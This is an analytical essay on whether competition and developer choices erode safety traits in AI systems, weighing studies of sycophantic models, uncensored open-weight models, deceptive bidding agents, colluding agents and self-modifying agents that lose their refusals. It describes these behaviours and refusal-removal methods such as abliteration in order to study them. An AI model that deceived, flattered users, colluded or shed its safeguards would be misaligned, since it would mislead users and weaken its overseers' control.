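| Admitting uncertainty | Positive if errors are free, near zero if they count | Capability score | Weak (two different models) |
| Resisting planted text | No visible trade-off, size unknown | Capability score | Weak (no comparison with and without) |
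| Not cheating on tests | Positive where nobody checks, otherwise zero or negative | Capability score | Weak (follows from grading rules) |

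## Have users and buyers selected against safety-relevant traits so far?

The studies of test scores and friction did not measure how much a safety trait slows a system's growth. Looking at which systems people have picked is more direct, but a falling share for systems with the trait proves little by itself. If the fast invoice agent is also cheaper, customers may have chosen it for its price, and its seller could add the approval step without losing them. Good evidence of selection against the step would come from comparing two agents that differ only in that step and tracking their shares over several rounds of adoption.

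Hardly any of the existing evidence does both. It consists mostly of counts of modified models, a few decisions by large buyers, and experiments in which real or simulated people choose between answers.

### Training models on what audiences choose

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches for the same Amazon product, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and social media posts for simulated readers. The table shows a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

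| Task | Model | Win rate against the same model before training | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior also increased in every run that tested for them.

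The paper's abstract makes the result sound more dramatic by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training runs. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. In the run with the 6.3-point gain in sales, deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%.

False claims can't explain much of Llama's success in sales. The share of pitches containing them rose by only about one in 300, while the win rate rose by almost six percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, that would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. Customers must mostly have rewarded something else, which came with a few more false claims. By the same calculation, false claims could explain up to two fifths of the gain for Qwen's social media posts.

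Success and honesty also changed independently in some runs. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely more successful. Llama's posts became more engaging while their rate of disinformation fell by more than a quarter. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would be a useful comparison, because the extra training may make a model less careful with facts regardless of which pitches win.

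El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama. Readers preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so its persuasiveness carried over to real people. This result doesn't show whether the falsehoods helped. For example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the original product description never mentioned. Showing people the same pitch with and without the word "silicone" would isolate the effect of the false claim. It would also help to let them receive the case, since a customer who gets the wrong material may return it and buy elsewhere next time.

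The buyer also never learned the truth in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where AI agents bid for contracts from a GPT-4o client that saw their claims but not their real abilities. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, the Qwen agent's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more lies.

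However, lying more was not enough to win. Before the agents rewrote their instructions, and when the rules didn't mention deception, they told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more often in longer negotiations, but it lowered win rates in six of the seven pairings of models and left the seventh unchanged. The experiment didn't test Ying and colleagues' claim that deception is "evolutionarily stable", which would mean that a few honest bidders couldn't spread through a population of liars. Testing it would require agents that leave copies and more than the single round of revision used here.

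Pilgrim and colleagues did follow lineages in their arithmetic market. When agents paid for tokens, the leading lineage made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% when the experimenters copied agents at random. Accuracy also fell by more than chance would explain. This is good evidence of selection, but the agents lost a skill rather than a safety trait.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the higher-scoring half of a population of agents survived each of ten generations of a game about giving. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o, under the same selection rule. The experiment had no comparison with random survival, so it's unclear how much selection contributed to these changes.

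### Do people return to an AI that flatters them?

There is more evidence about candor, or telling users unwelcome truths. Its opposite is *sycophancy*, agreeing with users and praising them whether or not they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or lawbreaking. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions.

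Users' actual choices are better evidence than their saying they will return, which is easy to do. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled AIs in random order: one that flattered them, one that was neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

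This preference might not eliminate candor. If all three styles stay available and everyone keeps using the one they like, flattery settles at about 55% of the market and the other two styles share the other 45%. The replicator equation predicts extinction because it gives each variant a single fitness, as though all customers wanted the same thing. Candor would be more likely to disappear if people's tastes shifted towards flattery as they used these systems, or if developers offered only the most popular style.

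There are hints of such a shift. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 1,364 people spent three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Those with the flattering AI felt more understood than the others from the beginning, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral AI. They also became less satisfied with their conversations with other people. But they were no less likely to drop out of the study than those with the neutral or challenging AI. If flattery kept people coming back, one might expect fewer of them to quit, although research participants may have reasons to stay that customers lack.

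*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between ratings and use. On average, participants rated an objective AI 3.66 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. Yet they exchanged about as many messages with the objective AI, 3.57 per discussion versus 3.28. They were also more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective AI than after talking to an ordinary one, so they probably found its candor unwelcome, as people often do.

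Flattery can also put users off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports comments from ChatGPT users, some of whom complained that its praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position, while others found the support therapeutic. The comments don't show how many users left.

People therefore like flattery more than candor, on average, but the evidence that they use flattering systems more is weak. A company could test this with the same kind of randomized trial as for safety filters, using a more candid version of the same model. Even if no customers leave, candor could still disappear if developers train new versions on user ratings.

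### Copies with their refusals removed

People who download an "uncensored" model are choosing one that lacks a safety trait, often because its name advertises this. Such models are made from *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and change. One method, called abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. Another retrains the model on examples of compliance.

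10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people republished these in 8,164 compressed versions, many of which run on ordinary computers. GPT-5 classified the models, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site, or at most about 1.7%.

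The models in the earlier study averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. Downloads were very uneven. The tenth most popular model had 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total. Download counts also don't show how many people used a model, because an automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times.

Some models labeled "uncensored" are not fully uncensored. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

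According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of Heretic, a program that removes refusals with a single command. In its first month, people used Heretic to make more than half of all new uncensored models. This growth is mostly a change in supply. When a modification becomes easier, more people make it, even if demand stays the same.

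The number of applications is a better guide to demand. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, new applications that use uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, at about the time Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, made such models easy to install. About 30% of the applications use the Dolphin family of models, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's availability in Ollama's catalog.

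Selection against refusals may explain only some of this. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, and their makers presumably wanted a model that wouldn't refuse. The others include chatbots and tools for processing documents. Some of their makers may have wanted fewer refusals of innocent requests, while others may have chosen a model because it was easy to get through Ollama. 10a Labs, however, regards removing the safeguards as a deliberate design choice in all the applications.

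We also don't know whether the share of uncensored models is growing. Their numbers have risen fast, but ordinary models may have multiplied as well, and neither study tracked the two together. One could match each uncensored model with the original it came from and compare their monthly downloads. If the uncensored copy went from one download per hundred of the original to two per hundred, it would be gaining share.

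Sales at Venice.ai would be even more informative because the same customers can choose there between uncensored models and mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their choices would still reflect differences in price and ability, but the company could correct for this by offering an original model and its uncensored copy at the same price.

Uncensored models can persist without winning the whole market. After Hugging Face took down one account that had published 936 compressed versions, copies remained available elsewhere, and a developer who wants the safeguards back can't recall those copies. But most people who make uncensored models start from models with safeguards, so they depend on developers to keep releasing new ones. Removing refusals from a stronger model gives them a better product than copying last year's uncensored one.

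### Cheap open-weight models from China

American companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models, mainly for reasons unrelated to refusals. A November 20, 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

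This could still reduce the share of models with strong safeguards if the Chinese models have weaker ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025. The most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The result is more than a year old and covers only one Chinese developer.

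Other tests don't show a consistent difference. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused only 7.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash only 2.7% and GPT-4o only 0.3%. When told to check for safety first, the Qwen and Gemini models both refused nearly 70% of the time. In the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, Chinese and American models lied at similar rates.

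A company can also add its own safeguards to an open-weight model, so the downloaded model's behavior doesn't determine how safe the finished product is. To tell whether American companies have lost safeguards by switching, and how many have, we would need to compare the products they ran before and after the switch.

Chinese models are also now commonly used to make uncensored models. 10a Labs found that they were the basis for 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has stayed close to half since then. This probably reflects the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models more than any special weakness in their safeguards, since people need a good open-weight model to start from.

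The House chairs want the government to select in the other direction by barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and by building up American open models. They also warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years, which suggests that companies don't switch as freely as they do in the simplest theories of selection. A ban by country of origin would increase the share of models with strong safeguards only if the replacements had them, and an American open-weight model with its refusals removed would presumably be allowed.

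### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

In one prominent case, a buyer objected to a restriction itself. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon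 case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Price and ability seem to have had little to do with this decision, so it is stronger evidence of selection against the restriction than companies' adoption of cheap models is of selection against safeguards. But Anthropic's limits were terms of use that it sought from a customer. A buyer might object in the same way to a disposition inside the model, such as a trained refusal to help with surveillance, but might also tolerate a model that declines some tasks more readily than a supplier that claims a say in how the buyer uses it.

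We also can't infer from one buyer's decision what will happen to the restriction across the market. The Pentagon is a large customer with unusual needs. Most businesses have no plans to build autonomous weapons, so the restriction doesn't affect them, and some may prefer a supplier that has it. If so, the market will probably split, with unrestricted systems in the military and restricted ones elsewhere. To measure the net effect, we would have to compare the business Anthropic lost because of the dispute with any it gained, and separate both from customers who came or left because of the quality of its models.

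### Agents that rewrite themselves

Selection could be much faster among *self-evolving agents*, which change their own memory, tools, instructions or weights as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such agents, asserts that competition eliminates safety-oriented variants because safety makes them slower and more likely to refuse.

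This claim is based on two earlier papers. One of them, *Safety Tax*, measured how safety training affects reasoning scores but didn't look at which models spread.

The other paper, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examines 15 ways in which groups of agents can go wrong, such as sellers that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, or agents that repeatedly grab the cheapest computing time. It supports the survey's point that testing agents one at a time can miss dangers that arise in groups. But none of the 15 scenarios involves agents whose safety affects how many copies they leave, so the paper provides no evidence that safe variants lose share.

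In the survey's own experiment, Lin and colleagues tried to plant 40 harmful instructions in Hermes, an agent framework that saves what it learns as reusable skills, and all 40 persisted. This supports the assumption that such agents pass on acquired traits, including bad ones, but it doesn't show that agents with the harmful instructions outcompete those without them. Lin and colleagues also warn that a 1% loss of safety per generation compounds to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6, but nobody measured the 1% rate.

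An experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to selection. They used a program called AFlow to search for the best way to organize an agent's work on coding problems. AFlow started with a workflow that wrote a single answer and tried variations for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the workflow with the highest test score. On a separate test, the refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% with the original workflow to 5.6% with the selected one.

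The winning workflow wrote three answers and then picked one. That may explain nearly all of the drop. If each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the last step picks a compliant answer whenever there is one, then the workflow refuses only when all three answers are refusals:

0.363³ = 0.048

This is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The coding problems were ordinary programming exercises, so refusing harmful requests couldn't have lowered a workflow's score. Selection favored making three attempts, and the loss of refusals was a side effect. A developer could keep the three attempts and tell the last step to refuse if any of them is a refusal. Shao and colleagues tried the milder instruction to pay attention to safety when combining the answers, and refusals rose only to 13.1%.

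In the other experiments, agents lost safety traits through learning, without competition between variants. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first and 54.4% after storing lessons from three rounds of programming work. Reminding it to treat these memories as references and to decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) show that an agent can learn to drop a useful habit. They trained a small model to use a coding tool on math problems, then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them from 59% to 45%. The scoring deducted 0.5 units more for using the tool than for reasoning alone, and gave 5 units for a correct answer to a hard problem. On average, the model therefore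 gained about 0.2 units per hard problem by using the tool less and lost about 0.7 by answering less accurately. Selection by score on hard problems would have favored agents that kept using the tool.

Their other experiment resembles the certification example, in which a trait becomes more advantageous as more agents have it. Eight agents decided whether to collude, and those that did gained only if enough others joined them. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds as agents saw it succeed, even among agents that the researchers had trained not to collude. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged agents from colluding. The agents imitated one another but did not reproduce, and three rounds are too few to show where the share of colluders would settle.

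Simulations do show safe variants disappearing from whole populations. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most strategies for aligning a population of models ended with deceptive models that scored well on tests but had little real value. No single countermeasure prevented this without a large loss of fitness, though a combination improved both fitness and honesty. Like the farming game's results, these depend on the simulation's assumptions, here about how models inherit beliefs and how tests reward them.

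In July 2025, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* noted that no benchmark tracked agents' safety over long periods of self-modification. Shao and colleagues have since followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It stayed safe for more than 50, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began granting refunds too freely. Experimenters could test whether competition spreads such habits by running many copies of this agent, giving half of them a fixed rule about refunds, and duplicating the ones that customers rate highest.

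## Do developers still decide which traits the next variants have?

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher decided which agents to copy. Outside the laboratory, companies make many such decisions. They choose what to train a model for, which candidate to release and when to retire it, and they can restore a lost safety trait in the next version. Nobody makes these decisions for a wild animal population. If developers control what each new variant inherits, an approval step might survive even if users favored agents without one for years.

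### Breeding or wild evolution?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are very easy to meet. They use Godfrey-Smith's finer scale of how close an evolving population comes to a textbook case of Darwinian evolution. In a textbook case, copying is accurate but not perfect, changes are mostly small, and success depends more on inherited features than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

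AI systems are also marginal cases of natural selection. Developers make large changes all at once. They also borrow ideas from competitors, so separate lineages mix. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and Boudry and Friederich give this foresight the most weight, especially in deciding which systems to keep. People controlled the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. Biologists usually define domestication as this kind of human control over reproduction.

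Selection under domestication can produce the opposite of selfishness. People killed dogs that attacked them or didn't let them breed, and many breeds became gentle. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication guarantees safety, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines. But they argue that competition can make a technology safer if customers care about safety and the law punishes failures. One of their examples is aviation, where the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy.

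This is a good reply to the prediction that AI systems will become selfish, but a much weaker one to the narrower claim about safety traits. Breeders who select cows for milk get more of it and lose whatever traits lower the yield. A company that breeds invoice agents for speed will breed out the approval step, probably faster than wild evolution would. Boudry and Friederich mention a related process that Darwin called *unconscious selection*, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. The claim about safety traits describes something close to this process.

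### Do competing developers have a choice?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, answered the breeding objection in advance. An appendix argues that people's choices are "highly constrained" by competition. Developers mostly select the traits that keep them competitive, which are often not the ones they would select for safety. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and suggests that nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection. (Both sides cite Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.)

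Hendrycks describes two other practical limits on developers' control. If one developer removes a harmful but profitable trait, another can sell agents that still have it. And once people depend on a system, it may be too late to change it, just as nobody can now switch off the internet and build a more secure one.

This argument becomes true by definition if it counts every choice a company makes under competition as natural selection. A more informative test is what would happen to a developer that chose differently. A company that would lose half of its customers by keeping the approval step has no real choice, but one that would lose one customer in a thousand could easily keep it. So the dispute depends partly on c, the cost of the trait, which nobody has measured in real markets.

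Hendrycks says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must argue that AI systems adapt slowly, come in few varieties and face little competition. But the studies of manufacturing firms suggest that selection can be weak even when there are plenty of competitors, since being more productive than others barely affected how fast those firms grew.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In a 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. The distinction appears in the paper's abstract, which The Living Library reprints.

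Boudry agrees with this distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and gives an example of each. Tierra is a sealed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets their goals, and parasites and deception have evolved among them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents, and the versions that do well on programming tests produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry considers it breeding because people chose the tests.

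Who is right about this example may not matter for a safety trait. If the tests contain only programming problems, nothing in them protects an approval step, no matter who picked the tests.

Müller and colleagues also object that the breeding analogy assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform that adopts the model may select for engagement. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders shaped dogs and crops too, and that their different tastes produced variety rather than one dominant type. This fair point suggests that some cautious agents will survive. But if thousands of people make the variants, no single developer can restore a lost trait in all of them.

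Another objection is that people select animals and AI systems for different traits. Müller and colleagues point out that the color of an animal's fur or the taste of its milk doesn't affect whether people can control it. People will probably select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess computers now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. That comparison seems weak, because a chess computer can only choose moves, while an agent with access to a company's bank account can do things its owner doesn't expect.

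In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers of complex systems can judge them only by their behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that makes a disastrous payment once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without making one. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That is true, but a developer may release a misjudged model to millions of people in a week, whereas misjudging a puppy left a breeder with one bad dog.

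Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They would check five things: whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether changes persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach outside its own environment. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record where each version's prompts, memories, tools and model components came from. Combined with usage figures, these records could show whether a safety trait was disappearing because users preferred other variants or because developers were changing the variants.

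### Separating selection from transmission

George Price, whose reading of Fisher's theorem came up earlier, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two causes. Let z be 1 for a variant that has the safety trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average of z over all use is the trait's share, x. Let w be a variant's fitness over one cycle, divided by mean fitness, so that the average of w is 1. Let Δz be the average change in the trait between a variant and its successors. Then

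Δx = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

E means the average over all current use, and Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w times z minus the product of their separate averages. The covariance measures the effect of selection, and is negative if variants with the trait grow more slowly than those without it. E(w Δz) measures the effect of transmission. It gives more weight to variants that grow faster, because changes to them reach more of the next generation.

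Suppose half of all use has the trait, with a relative fitness of 0.99 for variants that have it and 1.01 for those that don't. The effect of selection is

0.5 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.005

which is a loss of half a percentage point per cycle. Now suppose developers put the trait back into 10% of the successors of variants that lack it. The effect of transmission is

0.5 × 1.01 × 0.1 = 0.0505

or a gain of about five percentage points. The share rises from 50% to 54.55%, even though users favored agents without the trait throughout. Restoring it in just 1% of those successors would have been enough to hold the share at 50%.

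Transmission can just as easily reduce the trait's share. The loss counts as selection if customers leave a cautious agent for a fast one, and as transmission if the company removes the approval step in an update and keeps the same customers. The loss from transmission can be far larger. If one company has half the market and only its agents have the trait, an update could take the trait's share from 50% to zero in a single cycle.

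The equation is an accounting rule, so it holds for any population and predicts nothing by itself. Someone has to measure both effects to use it.

### How faithfully do models inherit?

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which models were derived from others. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, already had 147 members in five generations. The license differed between parent and child models in 15% of about 320,000 pairs, and the task (such as translation or text generation) differed in 23%.

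These comparisons measure transmission but not selection. A parent with a hundred children counts a hundred times in the average, just as Price's equation weights the change in a trait from parent to child (Δz) by the parent's number of children (w). Measuring selection would also require checking whether models with a given trait had more children than models without it.

Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licenses so that 84% of all license changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Restrictive commercial licenses generally came early in this order and permissive ones late. The license for Google's Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the terms as well. When a derived model had a different license, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that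 a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Some developers may also pick a familiar license without reading the parent model's.

A parent's model card, the page that describes the model's uses, limits and risks, was also about twice as long on average as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated. People who choose a derived model therefore tend to get less information about its risks. This information is lost between parent and child, regardless of which models users prefer.

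Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child had departed from the parent at random, siblings would usually have resembled each other less than either resembled the parent, because their differences would add up. So the people who modified a given model tended to change it in similar ways, which fits the breeding analogy well. Some of the resemblance may come from software that fills in the same template for every fine-tuned model.

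This evidence covers only labels and documents, and a model can keep its parent's license but stop refusing requests that its parent refused. Still, the figures suggest how unreliable inheritance can be. If 15% of successors in each generation lost a safety trait and nobody restored it, only 44% of the fifth generation would still have it, even if users neither favored nor avoided models with the trait. Sending the same harmful requests to a few thousand parent models and their direct successors would show the actual rate of loss.

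### How much restoration is enough?

Developers who restore a trait don't have to restore it everywhere. Let m be the fraction of successors without the trait that regain it in each cycle. Selection lowers the share at the rate c x(1 − x), as before, and restoration raises it at the rate m(1 − x), since 1 − x of all use lacks the trait. Together they give

dx/dt = (1 − x)(m − cx)

If m is less than c, the share rises when it is below m/c and falls when it is above, so it settles at

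x = m/c

With c = 0.02 and m = 0.01, that is 50%. If m is at least as large as c, every variant eventually has the trait.

| Successors that regain the trait per cycle (m) | Long-run share if c = 0.02 | Long-run share if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 2% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |

Biologists use the same arithmetic to explain why harmful genes persist. Selection keeps removing them and mutation keeps creating new ones, so they settle at a low frequency. (In this comparison, the approval step is the genetic disease.)

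A modest restoration effort can therefore save a trait with a small selection disadvantage, and it also slows the decline. With c = 0.02, m = 0.01 and monthly cycles, a trait that starts at a 90% share would fall to 77% after ten years, compared with 45% without restoration. But a trait with as large a disadvantage as the slow invoice agent's approval step would need twenty times as much restoration as one with c = 0.01 to reach the same long-run share.

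Accidental losses lower the share of variants that have the trait. At c = 0.02, if developers restore the trait in 1% of successors that lack it and accidentally drop it from 1% of successors that have it, the share settles at 29%, compared with 50% without accidental losses. If they drop it from 5%, the share settles at 13%.

A company that keeps the approval step in every release of its own agent prevents losses in that lineage, but not the losses that occur when customers move to a competitor whose agent lacks the step. Restoring the trait offsets those losses only if the competitor's agents regain it too. A law could require this, or the developer of a base model that both companies use could train the habit into that model.

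Safety practices can also spread among competitors, by imitation and by law. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules on which safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. These frameworks are traits of companies rather than of AI systems, and Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for their spread.

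In a true ecosystem scenario, this protection would disappear. If agents copied themselves onto computers that no developer controlled, nobody could update them and m would be close to zero. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such agents would favor the ones hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

### A flattering update

The claim is that a safety trait can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The evidence here comes from several recent decisions by AI companies that the companies have explained or outsiders have investigated, because market shares don't show what anyone decided.

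In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

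Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. This comparison and the company's automated tests both gave good results, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch the update because users seemed to like it.

Based on user approval, OpenAI decided to release an update, without deciding to make the model less candid. It is less clear whether OpenAI foresaw the loss of candor. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles discouraged it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Of the cases considered here, this one most closely matches the claim.

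OpenAI replaced a candid model with a flattering one in two days for nearly everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. This was faster than the change in the replicator equation, where customers drift from one model to the other over dozens of cycles. Three days after the rollout ended, OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In Price's terms, both the loss of candor and its recovery were transmission. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company was also changing its training and its standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

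The reversal is also evidence that developers still have some choice under competition, since OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in user tests. It isn't clear what OpenAI gave up by doing so, because a few days of use can't show whether people would have tired of the flattery. The public criticism probably made the decision easier, and a smaller loss of candor might have gone unnoticed.

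### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that developers take seriously. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a small group of companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

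In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into one that the model wins about 64% of the time. Experiments on the real site confirmed that entering several variants helps, even when they are identical. The advantage from identical variants is luck: if ten copies of one model get slightly different scores by chance, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high. Choosing the copy with that score changes the model's ranking but does not change its traits.

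Suppose the candidates really do differ in how much they flatter, and the correlation between flattery and score is 0.3. The best of ten candidates scores about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will on average be 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If the company builds its next ten candidates from the winner and repeats this for ten releases, with as much variation each time, flattery rises by 4.6 standard deviations. Darwin would have called this unconscious selection, because the company only wanted a higher score.

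The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about unfair rankings. It reports no loss of safety traits, foreseen or otherwise. It does establish that companies decided which variant to publish based on visitors' votes, a method that would favor any trait that wins votes. The companies could check for an effect on candor by comparing the variants they published with the ones they discarded.

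### A pledge to pause

Anthropic's decision of February 2026 concerned a company commitment, not a trait of its models. Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this promise with a list of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

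The stated reason is very close to Hendrycks's argument. The policy says that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

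But Anthropic also writes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". No competitor had overtaken it because of the pledge, and Anthropic reports that it had introduced the safeguards required so far at "reasonable costs". So the company gave up the pledge in anticipation of selection against it. The replicator equation doesn't model this, because its variants lose share only after they perform worse. Boudry and Friederich count on foresight to protect safety traits, but here it led Anthropic to remove one.

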